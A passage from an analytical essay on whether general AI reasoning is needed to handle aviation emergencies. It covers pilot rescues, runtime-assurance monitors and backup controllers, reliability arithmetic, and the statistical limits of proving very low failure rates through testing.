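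Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) make the case more carefully in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. The NASA researchers argue that judging people by accidents counts their failures and ignores their successes. Analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and some planners infer from this that flying would be safer without people. The researchers recall how Allied engineers in the Second World War mapped the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

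Holbrook and colleagues also quote a figure from a working group on cockpit automation, which says that crews have to deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. This is not an estimate of how often crews prevent accidents. It is not credible that all of these flights would otherwise have crashed, because airliner designers must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. Many of the interventions may also consist of following a standard procedure, which a narrow system could do.

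Manufacturers including Airbus wanted to let a single pilot fly the cruise on long routes while the other slept. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included a lone pilot becoming ill or falling asleep, the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up, and the loss of cross-checking. These are good reasons to keep two pilots in today's cockpits, but they are weaker evidence that emergencies call for general reasoning, because the risks come mainly from human physical limits and from having no one to catch a mistake.

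### From improvisation to software

After the Sioux City crash, engineers at NASA automated what the crew had done by hand. A pilot chose a direction and an angle of climb or descent on the autopilot panel. The software compared these with what the aircraft was doing, then moved the throttles together to correct the angle and separately to turn. Because it made small corrections continually, it could damp the one-minute cycle that pilots had failed to control in the simulator. In 1993 it landed an F-15 fighter, and in August 1995 it landed an MD-11, the airliner that succeeded the DC-10, on engine thrust alone.

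The task that seemed to require extraordinary pilots had become a control problem with a few inputs and outputs. But the demonstration was easier than the real emergency, because the MD-11 was undamaged, the test pilots could return to the normal controls, and a person still chose where to land. Airlines never put the software into service. Pilots also did better in a later emergency than the NTSB's simulator trials suggested they could. In November 2003 a missile disabled all the hydraulics of a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad, and its crew of three learned to steer with the engines and landed without loss of life.

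A critic can fairly object that engineers can always write software for an emergency that has already happened. Flight 1549 is a better test because a suitable program existed beforehand. By 2005 the aerospace engineer Ella Atkins and her colleagues had written a planner for aircraft that lose all thrust. It estimates how far the aircraft can glide, finds the runways within that distance, and ranks them by length, width, wind and other factors. It then looks for the shortest gliding path to the best runway and, if that path is too long, tries the next runway.

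In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins (2010) gave this planner the glide figures for an A320 and the recorded data from Flight 1549. The planner produced each answer in less than a second.

| Seconds after the aircraft's highest point | Height | Runway the planner could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,026 feet | LaGuardia 31, into the wind |
| 8 | 2,949 feet | LaGuardia 13, with a tailwind |
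| 12 | 2,789 feet | LaGuardia 22, with little to spare |
| 16 | Lower still | None |

By the NTSB's timings, the last workable turn came roughly half a minute after the bird strike. Atkins describes the limit as about sixteen seconds after the strike, but the planner measures time from the aircraft's highest point, which it reached about 19 seconds after the birds hit.

The accident investigators had pilots try to reach an airport in a simulator. In eight of the fifteen attempts that gave usable data, the pilot turned immediately and landed on a runway. Runway 13 at LaGuardia had the best results, with five successes in seven attempts. In the one attempt where the pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for recognising the failure and choosing what to do, the landing failed. Airbus said in a filing, quoted in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), that a return to runway 13 was "technically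 feasible" but that the river seemed the most appropriate choice.

The 35 seconds allowed time for human thought, and a planner could have saved much of it. Better sensors could have saved more time. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines without knowing how badly they were damaged. The NTSB (2010) noted that no engine then on sale could identify the type of damage and advise the pilots what to do.

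Even so, the planner's faster answer might not have been better. The planner had no model of terrain or buildings, and finding a path did not guarantee that the plane could land. Pilots who knew what was coming and turned at once still missed the runway nearly half the time, and a failed return could have meant a crash in the middle of the city. Once no runway was in range, the planner could not suggest a landing site, because its database did not include the Hudson. The NTSB concluded that, given the time a real crew needs to respond, the river offered the best chance of survival.

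The water landing itself may suit a machine better. Airbus had assumed in its certification tests that the aircraft would meet the water on a very shallow path. The investigators asked pilots to aim for half a degree, but in 11 of 12 usable attempts the path was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot managed a shallower one, by using the radar altimeter to level off a few feet above the water and letting the speed drop. This technique is precise and repeatable, much like what automatic landing systems already do over a runway.

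Atkins's planner also did not need to know that geese had stopped the engines. Volcanic ash, empty tanks or a maintenance error can stop them too, and the gliding problem is then much the same. Designers cannot list every cause of trouble, but they can prepare for the far smaller number of effects, such as lost thrust, a jammed control surface, a missing measurement or a broken radio link. This is the best reply to premise 2, and it covers Flight 1549 well. It covers United 232 only in part, because the designers had thought of the effect and dismissed it as too unlikely. Qantas 32 is the hardest case for it, because dozens of effects appeared together and the crew had to decide which of the prepared responses still made sense.

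### When people reason badly

General intelligence does not guarantee a good response, even when the right response is simple. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speeds. The procedure for this was to set a known nose angle and thrust and wait. One of the two pilots at the controls pulled the nose up instead, and the aircraft slowed and stalled.

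The speed readings came back within about a minute, and the stall warning sounded continuously for most of a minute. Neither pilot recognised the stall, nor did the captain, who had returned from a rest break. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

A program that simply held the published angle and thrust would probably have saved them. But the existing narrow system reached its limit first and left people who were not expecting it to deal with a confusing situation. The accident is therefore evidence against assuming that a general intelligence will make up for whatever the automation cannot do. It also shows that a narrow system needs a built-in response for when it loses its data. Some newer airliners can estimate their speed from other measurements, such as the angle at which the wing meets the air.

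### Keeping surprises out

Designers can also make surprises rarer by restricting the operating domain, the conditions in which a system may work, as EHang does with its short, stored routes. A remotely supervised cargo aircraft could stay over thinly populated areas to limit the harm from a forced landing. A regulator could approve only departure paths from which an aircraft without thrust can always reach a runway or open ground. That rule would be hard to meet at LaGuardia, which is surrounded by city and water.

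Restricting the conditions in which a system may fly protects it much better from dangerous places and weather than from broken parts. Geographic limits would not have prevented the engine disc failures on United 232 and Qantas 32, and they do not keep birds away. The system must also detect when conditions exceed its limits and have a safe fallback. Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, that fallback must work in the conditions that triggered it.

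### How many rescues a machine would have to match

A machine does not have to handle every emergency that a crew could handle in order to be safer overall. It can miss some rescues if it also avoids enough of the accidents that crews cause. To compare the two, count fatal accidents per million flights:

- h is the number that pilots cause.
- s is the number that would happen without pilots but that pilots prevent.
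- m is the number that the machine causes.
- q is the fraction of s that the machine also prevents.
- u is the number that neither can prevent.

With pilots, the total is u + h. With the machine, it is u + m + s(1 − q), because the machine adds its own accidents and misses some of the rescues. The u cancels, so the machine is safer when:

h − m > s(1 − q)

The left side is the gain from replacing human errors with fewer machine errors, and the right side is the loss from missed rescues. If the machine causes as many accidents as pilots do, it cannot be safer overall than they are, however well it handles emergencies.

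Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet at about 0.2 per million flights. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) reports that, according to accident statistics, the crew is a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. Multiplying the accident rate by 60%, and by the 80% figure for an upper end, gives a rough h of between about 0.12 and 0.16 per million flights. This range includes the rare crashes that pilots cause on purpose. It is probably too high, because a crew that contributed to an accident was not always its only cause.

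Suppose h is 0.15 and m is 0.05, so the machine causes a third as many accidents as pilots do. The machine's advantage is then 0.10, and the share of rescues it must match depends on s. The last column assumes forty million flights a year.

| s, rescues per million flights | q must exceed | Rescues a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 4 |
| 1 | 90% | 40 |
| 10 | 99% | 400 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 4,000 |

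If crews saved one flight a year as the crew of Flight 1549 did, s would be only 0.025, and a machine with the table's illustrative numbers would be safer even if it never rescued anyone. The captain reading therefore depends on there being many lesser-known rescues that a narrow system would miss, because a handful of celebrated cases is too few.

If there are that many, the requirement quickly becomes hard to meet. In AeroCopilotBench, the simulated-cockpit test, the best language model completed emergency procedures successfully in 72.6% of attempts. If q were also 72.6%, the machine would come out ahead only if s were below about 0.37, or 15 rescues a year.

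The calculation treats all fatal accidents alike, so the 184 people who survived United 232 don't count in the crew's favor. Counting deaths instead of accidents would correct that without changing the form of the inequality. The values of h and s are also for airliners with two pilots, and would be different for a single-pilot aircraft. If the only pilot has collapsed, which is the case Garmin built Autoland for, the human contribution to s is zero.

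Nobody knows s to within a factor of ten. Accidents are officially reported, but a prevented accident looks like an ordinary flight. To count one, an investigator must decide what would have happened if the crew had done nothing, or if a particular machine had been flying. Holbrook and colleagues found that pilots often don't report what they did to prevent an accident because they regard adapting to problems as part of the job. Flight recorders capture what a pilot did, but not why.

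One of their examples shows why the reasons for a deviation matter. An analysis of more than ten million arrivals at 32 American airports found that only 12.4% stayed within the published limits for both height and position. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, which would be evidence for human judgement, but others may have been following a controller's instructions or flying carelessly. The tracks alone do not show why each crew deviated.

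Researchers can estimate parts of s. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, has compared the time available to avert an accident with how flight crews performed, and uses this to calculate how likely a crew is to fail a procedure because of a mistake, a lack of time, or both. Running a machine through the same scenarios would give a fair comparison. But the method judges crews against a procedure, so it is least informative about emergencies that have no written procedure.

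### Reasoning models in driverless cars

Road vehicles provide a more direct test of whether general reasoning helps in rare situations, because developers can run the same driving system with and without it. Nvidia did this with Alpamayo-R1, a model it presented in October 2025 and began promoting to carmakers in January 2026. The model writes a short explanation of what matters in the scene, then plans a path. In difficult cases it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path, and it had fewer close encounters in simulation. It took about a tenth of a second for each decision, fast enough to use in a moving car.

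It is less clear that the written reasoning itself improves such plans. DriveMind (2025) introduced a set of driving questions with worked explanations, trained models on it, and then removed different parts of the information. The plans hardly changed without the reasoning text but became much worse without data on the car's own motion and route. In those models, the explanation seemed to accompany the decision more than to produce it. A sensible explanation could therefore wrongly reassure an engineer about how the car would behave in a new situation.

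Waymo uses general reasoning more narrowly. In December 2025 the company described a design in which a fast component handles sensor data and immediate reactions, while a model based on Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the fast component may find enough room to drive past, but the Gemini-based model can signal that the car should take another route. An aircraft could similarly use a general model as a fallback planner, with a simpler system checking its proposals.

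The burning vehicle is a good example of knowledge that nobody needs to program case by case, but one example doesn't establish a rate. Nvidia's 12% measures how closely the planned paths matched good driving, not q, the share of rescues that a machine would match. To measure q, a developer would have to compare the number of serious crashes the same cars have with and without the reasoning model, over enough miles for rare situations to occur.

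## Containing a component that can fail

According to Premise 3 of the argument from unreliability, nobody can predict when a general AI will make an error, and nobody can contain the effects. But the effects might be containable even if the errors are unpredictable. For example, a wrong flap setting does no harm if other equipment stops it from reaching the flaps. Engineers usually do this with run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor watches a component they don't trust and hands control to a safe backup when a limit is near. In Auto GCAS, which works this way, the fighter pilot is the untrusted component.

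### How the switch works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. A common one repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command. This controller may be a person, a neural network or anything else that engineers cannot fully verify.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there.
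3. If the simulated manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a state that the aircraft can safely maintain, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the switch sends the backup controller's command.

The monitor simulates the backup because it has to act while recovery is still possible. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer save it. If the car can slow down at a rate a, the highest safe speed at a distance d from the wall is:

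v = √(2ad)

At 50 metres, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the limit drops to about 88 kilometres per hour, and a slower monitor has to intervene earlier.

The manoeuvre must also leave the vehicle in a safe state. A car can stop, a helicopter can land, and an aeroplane can circle until someone decides what to do next.

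The monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so it gets no harder to check as the controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to recheck it whenever they retrain a network. The method therefore suits components whose errors nobody can predict. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that it adds to confidence in the primary controller and cannot entirely replace that confidence.

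The basic design is called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Airliners such as the Boeing 777 already use the idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the 777 has a complex controller for normal flight and a simpler one, derived from the 747's, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, and it revised the standard in 2021. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks themselves.

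The monitor is often simple enough to prove correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers had proved that the monitors' code matched its specification.

Even the backup may not need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a monitor that checks each new backup plan and keeps the last one that passed. If the next plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the stored one. This method kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

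### How good the monitor and backup must be

Suppose the main component makes f dangerous errors per flight hour. The monitor misses a fraction m of them, and the backup fails with probability b each time it takes over. Disaster follows if the monitor misses an error, or if it catches one and the backup then fails. The dangerous rate is therefore:

f × (m + (1 − m) × b)

When m and b are small, this is very close to f × (m + b). If f is one in a thousand hours, m and b must total about one in a million to meet the limit of one in a billion hours. For example, the monitor could miss one error in two million and the backup could fail one time in two million.

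The table gives the largest acceptable total of m and b for three main components. The second is the AI that makes one decision a minute and gets one in a million wrong. The third is an AI agent with a 27-hour time horizon that works five times as fast as a person.

| Main component | Errors per hour | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error per thousand hours | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
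| One decision a minute | 0.00006 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 6 |
| AI agent | 0.13 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 13,000 |

The agent's figures are too strict because they treat every failed task as dangerous, but the table still shows how much the required reliability depends on the severity of an uncaught error. For the first component, a monitor and backup that fail once in a hundred times are enough if the error would only add significantly to the crew's workload (a major failure condition), but they must fail 10,000 times less often if the error would destroy the aircraft.

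One in a million is still very demanding, but it applies to the simpler parts of the system. It is also a probability per error, not per hour, so engineers can feed a monitor bad commands one after another in a simulator instead of waiting a thousand flight hours for each one. However, the invented errors may not resemble the real ones.

Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for search-and-rescue drones in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*. They assumed that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails once in 100 million hours. To meet their limit of one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours, the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the computer's faults. If the computer is ten times less reliable, the monitor must catch more than 99.991%.

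Their calculation leaves out the backup because they put the probability of a second failure during the ten-minute flight home at only 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. They compare that probability directly with the hourly limit, although it applies only after a first failure. Multiplying it by the rate of first failures gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, so they were right that a second failure hardly affects the result. The whole analysis models a design that nobody has yet built or flown.

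### Shared causes and false alarms

The formula holds only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the main component has failed. A shared cause of failure violates this condition. Suppose 1% of the main component's errors come from a blocked speed probe, and the monitor relies on the same probe. The monitor will miss those errors, however well it catches the others. If the main component makes one error per thousand hours, undetected errors occur at least once per 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

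Components that run identical software can also fail together. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about shared causes of failure is a fault present in every copy of a program. The established defence is to build each version differently.

False alarms add a different risk. If the monitor hands over needlessly g times per hour, the backup has more chances to fail, and the dangerous rate rises by:

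g × b

If the backup fails once in every two million uses, and the monitor raises one false alarm every hundred hours, false alarms alone add five failures per billion hours, five times the limit. Designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real errors. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the choice of when to switch to the backup as a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. The designers of Auto GCAS knew that false alarms can also lead pilots to turn the monitor off.

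This calculation also assumes that a needless handover is harmless if the backup works as designed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic intervention endangered the aircraft even though it worked as designed.

### The 737 MAX

The software behind the two 737 MAX crashes was narrow and involved no machine learning. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

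The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

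In terms of the formula, MCAS had a false alarm and the crew was the backup. Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the uncommanded tail movement and counter it within seconds, so it classed unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. That classification allowed the failure to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and to result from a single faulty sensor.

The assumption about pilots was wrong partly because the sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The crew had to interpret several alarms while the nose kept dropping. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not included those other alarms when it tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

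A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the previous evening with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The human backup therefore failed in two of three real emergencies. Three cases are too few to estimate b, but b was clearly well above zero.

MCAS is strong evidence against trusting a system merely because it is narrow and simple, but weak evidence that the job needed general intelligence, since the people who were supposed to correct it already had that. Boeing revised MCAS without making the software more general. It now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

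### Learned controllers in a real fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. Neural networks that had learned by trial and error in simulation began flying it in December 2022 for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 the networks flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

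*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned experiment but reports no flights. In the experiment, a neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another under several layers of safeguards. A run-time assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. Separate automatic "safety trips" would confine it to part of its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

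The DARPA flights were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. It also describes a later team that took no more than six months to train a new type of network to fly the aircraft, whereas training for the DARPA programme could take years. Run-time assurance is useful when software changes that quickly, because the monitor can stay the same.

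A safety filter called Guardrails was tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person, rather than a neural network, was flying in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a safety filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft.

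These tests make it plausible that engineers can contain a learned controller in fast flight, but they provide little evidence about how often the filter fails. A filter that failed one time in ten would pass 14 independent tests nearly a quarter of the time. Any claim that m is close to one in a million has to rest mainly on the filter's mathematics and on how accurately its designers have modelled the aircraft.

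### Safety nets for a neural network

For a few tasks, engineers can find every mistake a network makes before it flies. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. One advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents.

The ACAS X table of advice can be too large for an aircraft's computer. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gibibyte. A neural network can store the advice in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers at the German Aerospace Center therefore trained networks on the whole table, compared their answers with every entry, and saved the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The system checks this list of corrections first and uses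 the network only if the situation is not listed.

| System | Situations in the table | Network correct | Corrections stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | About 2.2 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.8 mebibytes |
| Climbs and descents | About 36 million | 97.77% | About 810,000 | 223 mebibytes |

The combined system agrees with the original table in every listed situation. A better network only shortens the list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's requirements for learned systems by design, including a limit on errors outside the training data. The training data are the whole table, so they include every listed situation.

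That argument depends on the list being complete, and real encounters fall between its entries. The turning system lists 41 directions for the other aircraft, about one every nine degrees, and the software rounds each real encounter to the nearest entry. The proof doesn't show that the advice for that entry is right for the real encounter. An earlier study proved agreement across whole regions between entries, but only for constant speeds and for encounters at the moment of closest approach. The new tables are also much smaller than a certified system would need. The turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and covering the full range of conditions would take roughly 10,000 times as many situations.

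Safety nets also require the right answers to be known already. The collision-avoidance table supplies them, but no table lists every image a runway camera might record or every question a crew might ask a language model. The method is therefore strong evidence that a learned component can be trustworthy in a narrow role, but it is of almost no use for a general one.

### Language models that choose the fallback

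A conventional controller can land a drone precisely on a burning roof, because it models positions and speeds but not fires. A language model would probably classify the roof as unsafe, but it may take too long to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two so that the language model never operates the controls directly.

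A small, fast model compares a description of the drone's surroundings with records of normal flights. If the surroundings look unusual, a larger language model decides whether to carry on or use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the conventional controller plans a path to each fallback. It keeps the paths identical for as long as the language model may take to answer, so every option is still open when it does. In practice, the drone slows down to give the model time.

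In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the language model's chosen fallback every time. An earlier method that ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and a planner that started only after the danger became clear succeeded in 15%. These figures measure whether the drone could reach the fallback, not whether it was the right choice. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

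An 11% miss rate is far too high for a monitor that must miss fewer than one danger in a million. But a controller that cannot recognize fire would miss every danger of that kind, so adding GPT-4 would still catch most of them. Newer models may well choose better. Speed was a more immediate problem. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the answer arrives in time, and the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds. GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when the researchers timed it from a drone's computer.

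Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, ran the models' slow reasoning in advance, much as pilots discuss an engine failure before take-off. During normal flight, one model looks for possible landing places, which takes about six seconds, and another lists what could make a place dangerous, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone needs only about 1.3 seconds to plan a path that avoids those dangers. The landing-place model sometimes suggested spots near people or cars, so the later check is essential.

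Other projects also limit what the language model can decide. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site Selection* (2026) uses a small vision network to rule out clearly unsuitable ground before a language model judges the difficult sites. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) let a vessel's model choose only among paths that another program has confirmed are over open water. The model can also hold the vessel's position until a remote operator takes over, which may take more than 20 seconds.

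These designs weaken premise 2 of the argument from novelty, that only general reasoning can handle unforeseen situations. They use a general model for the unusual part of the problem, but that model doesn't have to be an AGI or always be right. If it makes a bad choice, the conventional controller still keeps the drone within its physical limits, though it won't prevent the drone from landing on a burning roof if the model has approved the landing.

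### Tasks with no safe backup

Run-time assurance needs a safe state to fall back to, and some tasks have none.

| Task | Safe backup state | What can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Stop | Fast traffic, a level crossing |
| Flying a small multi-rotor drone | Hover or land | A flat battery, people below |
| Flying an airliner in cruise | Circle, then divert | Fire, lack of fuel, loss of all engines |
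| Approaching a runway | Climb away | Loss of thrust |
| Gliding near the ground without engines | None | – |
| Guiding a missile that cannot be recalled | None | – |

If there is no backup, b is 1 and the formula reduces to f. Even a perfect monitor then doesn't help, so the main component has to meet the limit by itself. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) notes that an aircraft committed to an emergency landing is too low to reach another site. The crew of Flight 1549 were in that position when they were low over the Hudson.

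The last seconds of a landing in fog are a partial exception, because a fail-operational system falls back on another working autopilot rather than a safe state. A fighter too unstable to fly without computers needs the same kind of backup. If the main controller is a neural network, the backup has to be good enough to complete the task without it, and engineers may reasonably question whether they need the network.

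Many of a captain's decisions have a backup, but it is hard to specify when to use it. An aircraft can stay within every limit on speed and height while flying towards an airport where the weather is getting worse. Engineers can write a rule for part of the decision to divert, such as diverting while there is still enough fuel to reach another airport, but they cannot write such a simple rule for whether a passenger's chest pain justifies landing early. A monitor for that decision would need much of the same knowledge as the system it was checking. However, the aircraft would remain under control whatever the system decided, so a doctor or dispatcher on the ground would often have time to correct a mistake.

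## What testing and service records can prove

A formula such as f × (m + b) is only as accurate as the numbers put into it. The most direct way to find them is to run the system for a long time and count its failures. When failures are very rare, the count is usually zero, which proves less than people tend to assume.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is:

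P = e^(−λn)

A clean record would be surprising if λ were large. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives:

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n hours without a failure. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of running n hours without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the tested system's failure rate is below the bound.

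The table applies the rule to the certification limits. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Limit per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

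One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. Even if every airliner in the world carried the same component, accumulating that many hours would take about 30 years.

*Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports 800 automated hours for Joby's autonomous system. Even if the system had no critical failure in that time, those hours show only that the failure rate is below about one in 270 hours, which is too weak a limit even for a minor failure condition. Its 400 flights show only that the chance of a bad landing is below about one in 130, whereas European rules allow an automatic landing system to touch down too far along the runway about once in a million landings. Garmin Autoland's single real emergency landing rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. Because these figures are upper limits rather than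 estimates, both systems may be thousands of times more reliable than they suggest, but their flights so far cannot show it.

Each failure during testing increases the hours needed to show that a system meets its target failure rate. With no failures in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

### Why nobody can test their way to one in a billion

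*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

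They also ruled out the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

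Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that the limit doesn't apply to. If a function has to act only once a month, and a computer can run and check each test in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. This is encouraging for something like an emergency landing planner, provided the tests are realistic and someone can tell whether each answer is right. It doesn't help with a flight controller that acts ten times a second.

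*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, made the argument famous for cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

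Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, calls the resulting figure of 400 years "just silly", because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Jones is right about the arithmetic, but those cars would already be in public service, so the distance they covered could not serve as proof beforehand.

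This limit on testing applies to conventional software too. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from how a program was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that these methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Regulators accept flight software largely on the evidence of how engineers designed and checked it. Nobody has flown an autopilot program for three billion hours before approving it, so demanding that of a learned system would be inconsistent. The limit would also apply to an AGI, because the rule of three doesn't depend on how a system reasons.

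### Starting with some confidence

The rule of three uses only the test results, but engineers usually know a good deal about a system before it flies. Bayesian inference can account for that knowledge by starting from a prior belief and updating it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no useful prior belief about a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which gives even odds of running as long again. After 800 hours without a failure, the chance of completing an eight-hour day without one is 800 ÷ 808, or about 99%. The remaining 1% risk may be acceptable with a safety pilot aboard, but not on an airline's passenger flights.

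An observer with a strong prior belief can do better, but the result then depends on a belief that may be hard to defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces that problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. Their method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement. If there have been no failures, the worst case is that a good system only just meets its goal and a bad one is only just worse than the limit, since those two are the hardest to tell apart. Bayes' theorem then gives:

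odds after = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

Here p is the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out, ε is the design goal, and n is the number of miles or hours without a failure.

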